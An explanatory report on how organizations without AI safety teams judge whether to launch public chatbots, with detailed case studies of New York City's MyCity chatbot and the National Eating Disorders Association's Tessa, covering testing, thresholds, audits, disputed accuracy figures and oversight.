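# How Organizations Without AI Safety Teams Decide Whether to Launch an AI System

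## What a launch decision involves and what small organizations lack

Courts, charities, city offices and small shops now offer the public AI systems, most often chatbots that answer questions about services, rules or products. These organizations are *deployers*, meaning that they put an AI system to use, whether or not they built it. Few build their own, and most rely on a *vendor*, an outside company that supplies, builds or maintains the system. Large AI developers employ specialists to test a system before release. A legal advice charity with ten staff has no such specialists, but someone there still has to decide whether to launch the system.

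A *launch decision* is the choice to let real users rely on an AI system. It includes the choice to delay, narrow, pause or withdraw the system, so a deployer keeps making launch decisions for as long as the system runs. The first one usually follows a demonstration in which someone types in a dozen questions, the answers look good, and the director asks why the system can't be released to the public next month. At that point the organization knows the system can answer questions its makers thought of. It has little idea how often the system will go wrong when people misspell words, leave out important facts, or ask about something nobody planned for.

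### The parts of the decision

If a tenants' advice charity has a chatbot that explains eviction notices, its staff must decide what the chatbot is for and who will use it. Explaining what a notice means commits the charity to much less than telling a tenant whether to contest it, even if the software is identical. The chatbot's mistakes are also less dangerous for a caseworker who can spot them than for a tenant with four days left to reply.

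How much checking the charity owes its users depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do. Someone given the wrong opening hours wastes a bus fare, but someone given the wrong deadline can lose their home. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of 19 practitioners interviewed about testing language-model products, who said that "the right evaluation strategy has to be proportional to what is at stake".

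Test evidence for a chatbot comes mostly from a *test set*, a fixed list of questions with agreed good answers that staff use to score the system before and after launch. Real enquiries from the charity's phone line make better questions than invented ones. The list also has to be longer than most people expect. A chatbot that gets 5% of questions wrong will answer thirty random questions without an error about one time in five (0.95 to the power of 30 is 0.21). To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the charity would need roughly 300 questions with no mistakes, and the questions would have to resemble what the public will ask.

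Someone also has to set a *launch threshold*, the test result that the system must reach before release. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that choosing this threshold is separate from choosing what to measure, and that it involves a judgement about what performance is acceptable. Ninety percent correct may be fine if the failures are clumsy wording, but not if they are all errors about deadlines.

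Small trials with users can show whether a tool is useful. *PeerCoPilot* (2025), an assistant for understaffed behavioral health organizations, was evaluated with 15 support workers and 6 service users. Both groups said they would use it, and it gave more reliable and specific information than a plain language model. This is decent evidence that the tool is useful, but 21 people are too few to reveal a dangerous answer that occurs once in a thousand conversations. Its developers call for further evaluation.

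The remaining parts of the decision concern what happens after the public starts using the system. Users need to be able to reach a person through a phone number that somebody answers, not just a link to a contact page. Somebody has to monitor the system by reading conversations and complaints and rerunning the test set. A named person also needs the authority to switch it off. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a plan for a hospital tool that predicts how long patients will stay. The plan appointed clinicians who could stop the tool's use if it behaved abnormally or raised safety concerns. Without such a person, a caseworker who notices on Friday afternoon that the chatbot is giving out a wrong deadline has to find out who is allowed to switch it off, while users continue to receive the wrong date.

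### How a public-facing chatbot works

The central component is a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes fluent answers because it learned from fluent text. The prediction step does not check answers against the world, so the model sometimes produces a *hallucination*, a false statement presented as fact. Hallucinations are hard to spot because they read like the correct answers around them.

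Most deployers want answers from their own material, so vendors add *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system finds passages in a chosen set of documents and the language model answers from them. In a typical version, software cuts the charity's web pages and leaflets into short passages and converts each into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a tenant types a question, the software converts it in the same way and picks out the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It then sends the model those passages, the question and standing instructions ("answer only from these passages", "give the helpline number if unsure"), and the model writes the reply. All this usually runs on the vendor's computers, and the vendor often rents the model from another company.

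Retrieval makes hallucination less likely but does not eliminate it. The model can misread a correct passage, merge two passages that apply to different cases, or make up an answer when the search finds nothing relevant. Each layer can fail in its own ways and can change after launch.

| Layer | How it can fail | How it can change after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A page is out of date, or two pages conflict | The law changes, or staff edit a page |
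| Search | The software picks the wrong passage, or misses the exception that follows the right one | The vendor alters how the software splits or ranks passages |
| Language model | The answer contains a detail that no passage supports | The supplier replaces or retires the version in use |
| Instructions | The model breaks a rule, or a user's wording overrides it | Someone at the vendor or the charity rewrites them |
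| Hosting | The service goes down or exposes private data | The vendor adds a feature, raises the price or closes |

A test result therefore applies only to one combination of documents, search settings, model and instructions. If any of these changes, the old score is only a guess at how the new system will perform. A deployer that does not hear about changes cannot know when to test again.

Finding the cause of a bad answer is harder than noticing that the answer is bad. This is the gap that the title of van der Maden and colleagues' paper refers to. The practitioners they studied collected plenty of evaluation data but often could not tell whether the instructions, the retrieval or the model had caused a failure, so they could not fix it. Several found thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons of little use for the same reason. Before signing with a vendor, a charity can therefore ask whether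 the charity's staff will be able to see which passages the system retrieved for each answer. If they can't, they can collect complaints but will struggle to act on them.

### Who does the work of a safety team

A dedicated team would design the test set and debate the threshold. It would also run *adversarial testing*, in which people try to make the system fail, for instance by posing as a distressed user or coaxing the chatbot into ignoring its instructions. It would keep written records and have an incident plan that covers whom to call, how to take the system offline, and how to reach people who may have acted on a wrong answer.

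The records are probably the least appreciated of these. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, individual advocates did most of the work and had to improvise. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist roles, in-house testing procedures and internal databases of failures that users have reported. A company with such a database can draw on its earlier launches when it decides on the next one. An organization launching its first chatbot has no such records, and it won't have any for its second unless someone writes down what happened with the first.

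Large companies haven't solved this either. Deng and colleagues found that ownership of documentation was unclear and that records fell behind as models changed. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, they found organizations that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of teams at Microsoft in which only 36.3% had proper mechanisms for evaluating their language-model products. So small organizations lack staff and institutional memory more than they lack a settled method shared by professionals.

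In a small organization, the work falls to people with other jobs. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study carried out inside a start-up, says the task in small businesses goes to "whoever can spare the time". The start-up did have a governance officer, but the officer had been working alone, and most of what the company knew about governing its AI was in that officer's head or in documents that colleagues rarely opened.

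The people who usually stand in for a safety team can each judge only part of the system. An IT manager can assess security and hosting but not whether an answer about eviction is right. A lawyer can read the contract and estimate liability. The programme lead knows the subject and is the best person to write the test set, but is often also the person who proposed the chatbot and wants it to succeed. Consultants may bring experience of other launches, but the organization loses that experience when they leave. In city governments, purchasing staff do some of this work. The vendor knows the system best, so its test results are useful, but they are a poor substitute for the deployer's own because the vendor is usually paid to deliver the system.

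*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) assigns testing before release to developers and independent auditors, and monitoring afterwards to operators and governance teams. Of these four, a small charity has at most the operator. The practitioners interviewed for the study sensibly suggested that such organizations add AI checkpoints to their existing risk, compliance and security controls. A charity that already requires a second signature on large payments, for example, could require one on a chatbot launch. That would settle who decides, but the person signing would still need test evidence.

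### How short of staff and skills these organizations are

Rotter and Bailkoski (2025), in *AI Adoption in NGOs*, reviewed 65 English-language studies of AI in non-governmental organizations from 2020 to 2025. They classed organizations with fewer than 15 employees as small and those with more than 50 as large. Large organizations can hire technical experts and build systems with university or industry partners, while small ones tend to use off-the-shelf tools. In crises, organizations improvise their information systems, lose the records, and start again next time. The review also repeats advice to test systems before deployment and begin with small pilots. Its evidence on small organizations is limited, since only 9.2% of the studies, about six, specifically concerned them, and more than half did not specify a size.

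*AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 AI and technology leaders, eleven of them in environmental organizations, conducted between March and May 2025. Interviewees said salaries were too low to attract engineers, so non-specialists usually evaluated tools and systems. Nine of the 15 reported considerable dependence on outside AI companies. Many pilots never became regular services, sometimes because the organization lacked capacity and sometimes because it had considered a use and rejected it. One organization avoided AI in recruitment over concerns about bias and privacy. The sample leans heavily towards large international organizations in rich countries, and the researchers recruited through a network they already worked with. If organizations of that size leave evaluation to non-specialists, a charity of ten people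 probably does too, but the study did not measure that.

The soundest recent numbers come from Canada. Lasby and Baker (2026), in *The State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Canadian Nonprofits*, surveyed 963 organizations in mid-2025 and weighted the answers by size, region and field. Eighty percent used AI in some way, which the authors treat as an upper estimate because non-users were less likely to respond. Ten percent had a written policy on AI. Only 9% had hired a consultant for AI work and 16% had turned to a support network. Policies vary with staff size, though not in a steady climb:

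| Paid staff | Have an AI policy | Developing one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 81% |
| 1 to 4 | 6% | 18% | 76% |
| 5 to 9 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| 10 to 24 | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| 25 to 99 | 12% | 35% | 53% |
| 100 or more | 45% | 29% | 26% |

An organization with 60 employees is hardly more likely to have a finished AI policy than one run by volunteers. Having a policy is also weak evidence that an organization is ready to launch an AI system, since these policies mostly cover what data staff may paste into a chatbot and how to check its output.

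A survey with looser sampling found a similar pattern. NTEN and Bridgespan's *2026 State of Nonprofit AI Adoption and Governance* (2026) was open to anyone working in a nonprofit or foundation and drew 917 responses. *Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34% named staff capacity or time to learn as a major barrier and 29% named missing policy, governance or strategy, compared with 27% who named cost.

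Small governments look similar, though the evidence is thinner. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) reports responses from 35 self-selected participants, mostly senior staff in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs. Most had no policy on generative AI, and half named lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible use. They wanted to hear what had worked for neighbouring governments much more than they wanted formal written guidance. According to American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?*, published in November 2024, only 11% of local government IT executives said that one person was responsible for coordinating AI development. That figure may well have risen since.

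None of these surveys covers whether an organization tested a system before the public used it, or who could have stopped the launch. Surveys of hospitals come closer, but for other organizations the evidence consists of individual cases.

### Which launches leave a record

The ten cases that follow range from chatbots that failed in public to purchasing practice and law. They were chosen because they are well documented, which skews them toward launches that went badly enough to interest journalists, courts or auditors, and toward launches where the organization published its own account. Organizations that publish tend to be the ones with testing to describe, and they choose what to include.

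Most launches probably fall into neither group. A charity that tried a chatbot for a month and quietly dropped it leaves no record, and nor does a town whose untested chatbot has worked tolerably for two years. The share of failures among the cases therefore doesn't show how often launches fail. The cases may also make careful testing look more reliable than it is, because an organization that tested carefully and still got a poor result has little reason to write about it.

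## New York City's MyCity chatbot: launched as a beta and never finished

New York City launched its first citywide AI chatbot much as a small organization might, with too few technical staff for the project, heavy reliance on vendors and little record of how anyone had judged the chatbot ready. From autumn 2023 until early February 2026, the chatbot answered questions about running a business in the city, many of them about the law. City officials called it a beta the whole time. A *beta label* is a public notice that a system is still in testing and may be wrong.

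### The launch and the promise of accurate answers

The chatbot was part of MyCity, a portal that Mayor Eric Adams's administration was building as a single entry point to city services. It most likely went live in September 2023, a few weeks before the city held an event for it. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), by the city's elected comptroller, gives September as the launch date, as does New York City's *LL35* (2025), a list of algorithmic tools that a local law requires the city to publish. The city's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, also named September in council testimony, included in citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024). Press reports give October because Adams announced the chatbot on 16 October.

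In the press release *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including help with following regulations and avoiding fines. Further down, it described the site and the chatbot as still in beta.

Adams went further in person. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the event, he says that a chatbot that drew on the whole internet would repeat misinformation, but this one drew only on pages the city knew to be accurate, so users would get "the accurate and correct information". However, a language model can hallucinate even when it works from accurate pages, so someone still had to check the answers.

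The evidence presented that day was about convenience. Kevin Kim, the commissioner of Small Business Services, asked the chatbot how to start a restaurant and showed the audience the steps it listed. A restaurant owner from Staten Island said she used the site every day. Fraser said the city had used the business community to make sure the site was right. But business owners were going to use the chatbot because they didn't know the rules, so they were poor judges of whether its answers were correct, even if they could judge well how easy it was to use.

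Fraser's Office of Technology and Innovation bought the technology and Kim's department supported the content, according to New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022*. Rakesh Malhotra, co-founder of Nuvalence, which worked on the chatbot with Kim's office, later told a panel that the question in their meetings was always "How do we get to yes?", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Malhotra said the team worked through concerns, "but not as a means to slow things down".

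No finished citywide review process existed that could have slowed things down either. At the same event Adams released a plan to develop a framework for evaluating AI tools. A year later, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2024) listed the risk assessment and project review process as in progress. Monitoring of AI tools in operation was still to come, as were purchasing standards for AI. (State auditors have separately examined the city's AI governance.)

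### What journalists found after five months

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, tested the chatbot with questions a landlord or shop owner might ask. Its article *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, published on 29 March 2024 and reposted in 2026, reported several wrong answers. Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal assistance nonprofit Legal Services NYC, found the two about lockouts and rent in her own tests.

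| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' tips | An employer may take them | An employer may not, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Cashless shops | No regulation requires a business to accept cash | A city law of 2020 requires it |
| Housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept tenants who use them | Landlords must, except in some small buildings where they or their family live |
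| Schedule changes | No regulation covers telling staff | Rules exist |
| Lockouts | A landlord may lock out a tenant | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Rent | No limits apply | Limits apply to the city's many rent-stabilized homes |
| Funeral prices | A business may conceal them | The Federal Trade Commission forbids it |

In all seven errors, the chatbot said something was allowed that the law forbids or restricts. The city did not explain the cause at the time, but two explanations are plausible. A language model may write that no rule exists when the search step finds no passage about one. It may also fall back on what it learned in training, and many American cities have no law against cashless shops or refusing vouchers. In either case, the chatbot would do worst where New York's law is unusual, and newcomers to the city most need to hear about those rules.

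The chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten Markup staffers then each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot had been right even a quarter of the time, and each attempt was independent, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about 6% (0.75^10), which suggests the error was frequent. A spot check by one member of staff could still have happened to get the correct answer and missed the problem.

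The journalists' tests show that the errors were easy to find without trick wording. A test set of a few dozen basic questions from housing and employment lawyers would very probably have caught several of them. The tests do not give an overall error rate, because the journalists chose the questions and reported the failures.

Nobody knows whether anyone acted on the false answers. Andrew Rigie, who heads a trade group for the city's restaurants and bars, told The Markup that a business owner had pointed out inaccuracies to him and that he had seen errors himself. Five months earlier Rigie had praised the new business site in the city's press release.

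### Adams's defence and the repairs

Adams kept the chatbot running. At a press conference on 2 April 2024, he conceded that it was "wrong in some areas" (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*, Associated Press). He presented public use as the normal way to find faults, saying, "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done." Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the approach "reckless and irresponsible".

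Adams has a point that real users ask things developers never think of, but the city already had a large supply of real questions. It runs the 311 phone line, which Fraser described at the launch as probably the nation's largest information service, and he said over 70% of its calls only ask for information. Staff could have taken a few hundred business questions from 311 and Kim's department, agreed on the right answers with the city's lawyers, and tested the chatbot on them before any shop owner saw it. Instead, journalists tested it with their own questions after the launch. Adams said he had given The Markup's whole story to his team and told them to fix the problems.

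The chatbot still gave wrong answers after the published errors were fixed. The day after the press conference, Offenhartz reported, it answered that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese bitten by rats if it told the customers.

According to its compliance report, the city then rewrote the model's instructions several times in April 2024 and switched to a new OpenAI model in May and another in June. The report credits each change with improving responses but gives no scores. The city did not add question classification or display its metrics on a dashboard until August 2024, about eleven months after launch. Before then, it may have had little basis for comparing new versions with old ones.

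The city also changed how it described the chatbot after The Markup's investigation. The chatbot's page had said it was "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", with a small note that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The city then labelled it "a beta product" more prominently and told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The chatbot itself answered yes when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

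### What a beta label does for someone with a legal question

A beta label is enough for some users, such as a restaurant group that can ask its lawyer to confirm the chatbot's answers. The label is also honest, and the technology office relied on this when it told Engadget that the chatbot was a "clearly marked pilot beta product" with a disclaimer that people should double-check its answers.

A shop owner without a lawyer gets much less from the label. It covers every answer equally, so it gives her no reason to doubt the wrong answer about cash more than the right answer about permits. An answer that no rule exists is hard to check, because she would have to search for a law she has just read doesn't exist. The city told users on the chatbot's page to check the links in each answer, but The Markup found that the chatbot often gave none. Checking also meant reading through the city's web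 pages, which Kim had said users would no longer have to do.

The warning against using the answers as legal advice also ruled out most of the uses the city had offered. Whether an employer may keep tips is a legal question, and so is almost any question about complying with codes or avoiding fines, the topics in the launch announcement. Whether such a disclaimer protects a deployer in court is a separate question. On the same panel as Malhotra, Kim had alluded to Air Canada's legal trouble over its chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government."

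The people with the most to lose never saw the label. If a landlord believes the chatbot and turns away a family with a voucher, the family doesn't know a chatbot was involved. Neither does a waiter whose employer starts keeping the tips on the chatbot's advice. A disclaimer can at best shift responsibility to the user, and much of the harm here would have fallen on other people. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) includes a worked example in which the information a public chatbot generates counts as a material impact on the public.

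A beta can be a real test if it has limits. In March 2024 the same technology office tried an AI voice system on its information line. According to the New York City tools list, the pilot ran for 21 days and was open only to callers who dialled 211, a less prominent number than 311. The MyCity chatbot had no comparable limit on who could use it and no published end date, and the city did not state what results would lead it to launch the chatbot fully or withdraw it.

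### The expansion to 311 content

The city's next launch decision was to widen the chatbot's scope. Fraser made the case at a September 2024 council hearing, transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality* (2024). He called the chatbot a first test in a limited field and said it "seemed to work out very well for us". He described the hallucinations as "initial sentiment feedback" from the press that the city could refine, and argued that opening the chatbot to everything 311 covers would shorten waits for callers who needed urgent help.

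That benefit was real and worth pursuing, but the evidence that the first phase had gone well was much weaker. Fraser cited the more than 19,000 people who had asked the chatbot questions. The city also counted 16 questions or complaints about the business site in all of 2024. A low number of complaints would be reassuring if users could recognize a wrong answer, but an owner wrongly told that she can refuse cash may not learn of the error until an inspector arrives.

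In March 2025 the city added the 311 content. The chatbot then also covered childcare, rubbish collection and cash assistance, and its audience now included members of the public who might have less time and money than a business owner to check its answers.

### What the Comptroller's auditors found

Brad Lander, then the New York City Comptroller, published the audit on 30 December 2025. It covered the whole MyCity portal, with a few pages on the chatbot.

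The auditors wanted to know how the city had tested the chatbot, and the agency gave them a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The summary had too little detail for them to tell whether the testers had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers, or how often testing took place. Two years after the test, nobody could show an outsider which questions the testers had asked, how many answers were wrong, or who had decided that the result was good enough, though this doesn't prove that the city tested badly.

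The auditors also cited one of the agency's own weekly reports, in which staff reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. It had left 23 unanswered, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. The audit does not explain how staff chose the 48 questions, so the result can't be used to estimate the share of all questions that went unanswered.

The auditors also tested the chatbot themselves. When they asked where a restaurant could leave its rubbish, it replied that it only knew about New York City government topics, but when they repeated the question word for word, it gave a detailed answer. It gave no useful reply about summer camps "for kid 5 year old" but answered well when they wrote "for 5 year old kid". Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the result. The auditors noted that these inconsistencies could most affect people with learning disabilities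 and those who speak English as a second language.

The audit's examples are mostly refusals and inconsistencies, whereas those in the 2024 press reports were false statements. This is consistent with The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), which observed that the city had improved some answers but also seemed to have narrowed what the chatbot would respond to. Refusing to answer does less damage than wrongly telling someone that something is allowed. The auditors retested questions the chatbot had answered wrongly in press reports, but they published no separate results for them, so it is unclear whether the chatbot still gave wrong answers about tips and vouchers in 2025.

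The agency rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations. Only one specifically concerned the chatbot, and it called for structured adversarial testing. In its written reply, which the New York City Comptroller printed with the audit, the agency said that it already did such testing and reviewed responses every week for accuracy, relevance and bias. It accused the auditors of lacking technical expertise and of relying on "isolated examples without proportional context." The complaint about isolated examples is fair, since the auditors never said how many questions they had asked. The agency also argued that generative AI will sometimes give different answers to the same question. That is true, but it is a reason to measure the variation. The agency's report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses. Reviewers who read each answer once a week will rarely find any, because finding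 them requires asking the same question several times.

Officials told the auditors they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta. The agency said in writing that the chatbot remained in beta while the agency continued to assess it.

The city had a written launch threshold for speed. Its policy requires public applications to pass performance tests before release, and simple pages must respond in under three seconds on average. The auditors and the agency argued at length over which time limit applied to the chatbot and whether it met the standard. The audit describes no equivalent threshold for correct answers.

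### Why the disputed percentages don't settle the matter

The auditors reported that 71% of user feedback was negative, and the agency put negative feedback at about 2.25%, but both figures can come from the same data.

In July and August 2025, users asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions. Seventy respondents pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 50 of them (71%) gave negative feedback. Dividing those 50 by 2,200 questions instead gives 2.3%, close to the agency's number. The auditors noted that the agency divided by the number of ratings in its own weekly reports but switched to the number of questions in its reply.

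Users rated only about 3% of questions (70 of 2,200), so neither 71% nor 2.3% is a reliable dissatisfaction rate for all users. The 71% figure holds only if users who left no rating felt the same as those who did, and annoyed users may well be more likely to leave one, while the 2.3% figure holds only if everyone who left no rating was satisfied. Without some assumption about the other 2,130 questions, the rate could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

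Even a complete set of ratings would not measure accuracy. A landlord who wants to refuse vouchers may give a thumbs-up to the false answer that he can, and someone who is correctly told that she owes a fine may give a thumbs-down.

The accuracy figures have a similar problem. The agency claimed that more than 95% of responses were accurate, and elsewhere in its reply gave a range of 95% to 99%. The auditors recalculated the rate for August 2025 and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. They explained that the agency had divided by the number of prompts "recorded" instead of the number of questions asked. The auditors did not state why some questions were missing from the count of recorded prompts.

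Suppose, for illustration, that users ask 100 questions, the log records 89 of them, and reviewers judge 85 of the logged answers accurate. The accuracy rate is 95.5% if we divide by the 89 logged questions, and 85% if we divide by all 100, as the auditors' method does. Finding the true rate would require someone to review the 11 unlogged questions. It could be anywhere from 85%, if the chatbot failed on all of them, to 96%, if it answered them all well.

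| Figure | Calculation | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 71% negative | 50 of 70 ratings | Silent users felt like those who gave ratings |
| About 2.3% negative | 50 of about 2,200 questions | Every silent user was satisfied |
| Over 95% accurate | Accurate answers as a share of prompts recorded | Unrecorded questions went as well as the others |
| 84.8–92.7% accurate | Accurate answers as a share of questions asked | Every unrecorded question failed |

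Both accuracy figures also rest on the agency's own judgement of which answers were accurate. The auditors added that the agency's rate left out responses it had marked as having "room for improvement". On 2,200 questions, 95% accuracy would leave 110 inaccurate answers, and 84.8% about 330. Whether either number of errors was acceptable depends on what the inaccurate answers told people to do.

The city could have measured the chatbot's performance better by drawing 300 questions at random from everything users had asked and having staff who knew the rules grade the answers. The staff would have needed to count refusals, minor faults and dangerous errors separately. With accuracy around 90%, a sample of that size gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. In summer 2025, users asked an average of roughly 35 questions a day, few enough for a small team to read every one.

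### Fifty vendors and the missing records

The city first planned to build MyCity with its own staff. The technology office told the auditors that it didn't have enough people, so it hired about 50 vendors for planning, design, development, quality testing and maintenance. By October 2025 it had spent more than $100 million on the portal through over 120 agreements, with a small part of that going to the chatbot.

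One firm, Innovative Business Concepts, received $2.5 million under contracts that called for a roadmap, project plans and cost estimates. The auditors asked for these documents for months and concluded that the city could not show it had received them. The agency disputed this, saying it had handed over hundreds of pages, including the firm's high-level roadmap. It said the firm had done planning work only from July to September 2022, and that later consultants had written more detailed plans for each part of the portal. It also accused the auditors of expecting one master plan for a project that the city was deliberately building in short cycles.

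The agency may be right about how modern software projects run, but its account also helps explain why the records were so hard to use. One set of consultants, and then several others, held the planning knowledge, and the tracking was spread across many documents. The agency showed the auditors a project management tool with 53 short work cycles for the chatbot, the business site and the portal's shared services. A log like that can show which tasks the developers finished without showing why someone decided that the chatbot was fit for the public.

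Sources differ on which companies were involved in the chatbot. Fraser said at the launch that an internal team had led the work with outside partners, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The city's tools list for 2024 names Microsoft and the consulting firm EY, but not Nuvalence, whose co-founder described working on the chatbot with Kim's office.

The audit doesn't establish that the number of vendors caused the gaps, and a badly run in-house project can lose its records too. But the agency came close to making that connection when it rejected a recommendation on project management. It conceded that a larger in-house technical staff would help it build "institutional knowledge" and rely less on consultants, and said the project had faced staffing problems from the beginning. The agency's budget plan included 24 new full-time staff to replace 16 consultant positions.

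### The shutdown

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 facing a $12 billion budget gap. At a press conference late that month he proposed cutting the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable" and said had cost around half a million dollars. The Markup reported that building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000 and that the running costs were unclear. At the launch, Fraser had been unable to give reporters a figure.

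A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the reporting by The Markup and its partner newsroom, The City, and presented the chatbot to him as a possible way to save money. His spokesperson did not mention the month-old audit or any test by the agency. Judging by the public account, the decision to end the chatbot rested mostly on evidence that Adams had in April 2024, though the mayor and the state of the budget had changed since then.

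By 4 February 2026 the city had taken the chatbot down. A notice on its page said the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website. The city did not announce any results from the test.

The city's Department of Youth and Community Development has used a much less ambitious chatbot since 2020. It gives preset answers about the department's programmes, according to City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). Preset answers can be out of date, and the software can pick the wrong one, but staff can read every possible answer before the public does. The chatbot handles an average of 2,100 requests a day, nearly as many as the MyCity chatbot received in two months, though the two may count requests differently.

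## The National Eating Disorders Association's Tessa: a tested chatbot changed by its vendor

Tessa was originally a chatbot that could only send replies people had written in advance. It had been tested in a randomized trial, which is far more evidence than New York had for MyCity. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, put Tessa on its website in February 2022 and took it down on 30 May 2023, after users reported that it was giving weight-loss advice. By then the vendor had added a feature that composed new answers, and NEDA's chief executive says nobody had told the organization.

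### The prevention course and its trial

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that designed Tessa, with funding from NEDA. The team already had an online course that lowers the risk of eating disorders. It worked better when a trained moderator encouraged each participant, but according to the medical news site MDedge, moderators spent more than 45 minutes per person, which made the course too expensive to offer widely. The researchers hoped a chatbot could supply some of the encouragement. The company X2AI, which later became Cass, provided and ran the software.

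Tessa led users through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and bingeing. It sent a prewritten message, the user typed a reply, and the software picked the next prewritten message, partly by using an AI algorithm that sorted comments into positive, negative and unsure. Phrases such as "hurting myself" set off a crisis module that referred the user to a hotline. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it used AI. That's fair, but the algorithm could only pick replies from a list, so it could pick the wrong one but couldn't write a diet plan.

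Fitzsimmons-Craft's team published the trial as *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). The researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, with an average age of 21, to Tessa (352) or a waiting list (348) and followed them for six months. Concern about weight and shape fell about 0.2 standard deviations further among Tessa's users at both three and six months, which is a small effect. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, the average Tessa user improved more than about 58% of the women on the waiting list, compared with 50% if Tessa had no effect.

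The odds of staying free of an eating disorder were about twice as high with Tessa as on the waiting list (odds ratio 2.13 at six months, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). The researchers found no difference in depression, anxiety or how much the women accepted thinness as an ideal. Overall symptoms of eating disorders improved more with Tessa at three months but not at six. Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist on NEDA's research council, told MDedge that the waiting-list comparison made it hard to judge Tessa against other kinds of help. Still, the trial is good evidence that the scripted course was somewhat better than nothing for young women at risk.

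### What users typed and how Tessa replied

The same group also studied what went wrong in Tessa's conversations. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, most of whom had come through social media. When Tessa asked one user for a small healthy eating goal, the user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa gave a scripted reply telling the user to take a pat on the back for the hard work. Another user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa replied that it was awesome that she could recognize a moment of confidence.

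The researchers replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording. They admitted that the new reply to "Don't eat" still didn't address the plan to stop eating. Their repairs also caused some of the faults. After they added a reminder message in January 2020, some users who typed "STOP" kept receiving messages. By March 2020 most of the faults were gone, and the reviewers found only a few minor errors in the next 26,305 lines of user comments.

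In January 2022, a month before NEDA launched Tessa, Chan and colleagues published advice for anyone running such a chatbot. They recommended reading transcripts even after the chatbot was finished, because any change could introduce new faults. They also recommended logging every change.

### Closing the helpline

For more than a year Tessa ran alongside NEDA's helpline, which had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and 90 to 165 volunteers. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that nearly 70,000 people used the helpline in the year before it closed. Contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, and more of them involved suicide, self-harm or child abuse. Staff could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply.

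On 31 March 2023 NEDA told its staff and volunteers that it would close the helpline. Managers said in an email that NEDA now counted as a mandated reporter, legally required to report problems such as child abuse, and that this was raising its insurance premiums. Lauren Smolar, a vice president, said the volunteers had no crisis training and NEDA couldn't accept that responsibility.

The staff had just unionized. In Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023), a helpline worker writes that they had asked for adequate staffing, training and chances of promotion, but not for more money. NLRB's *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board's election record, shows a vote of four to none, certified on 27 March. NEDA announced the layoffs four days later. The union filed a charge over the dismissals and NEDA's alleged refusal to bargain, but NLRB's *NEDA*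 (2023) shows that the board approved the charge's withdrawal on 31 May, so there was no ruling. NEDA denies any connection and says it had been considering the closure for three years. The timing looks bad for NEDA, but the helpline's problems were also real. Neither explanation shows that Tessa could do any of the helpline's work.

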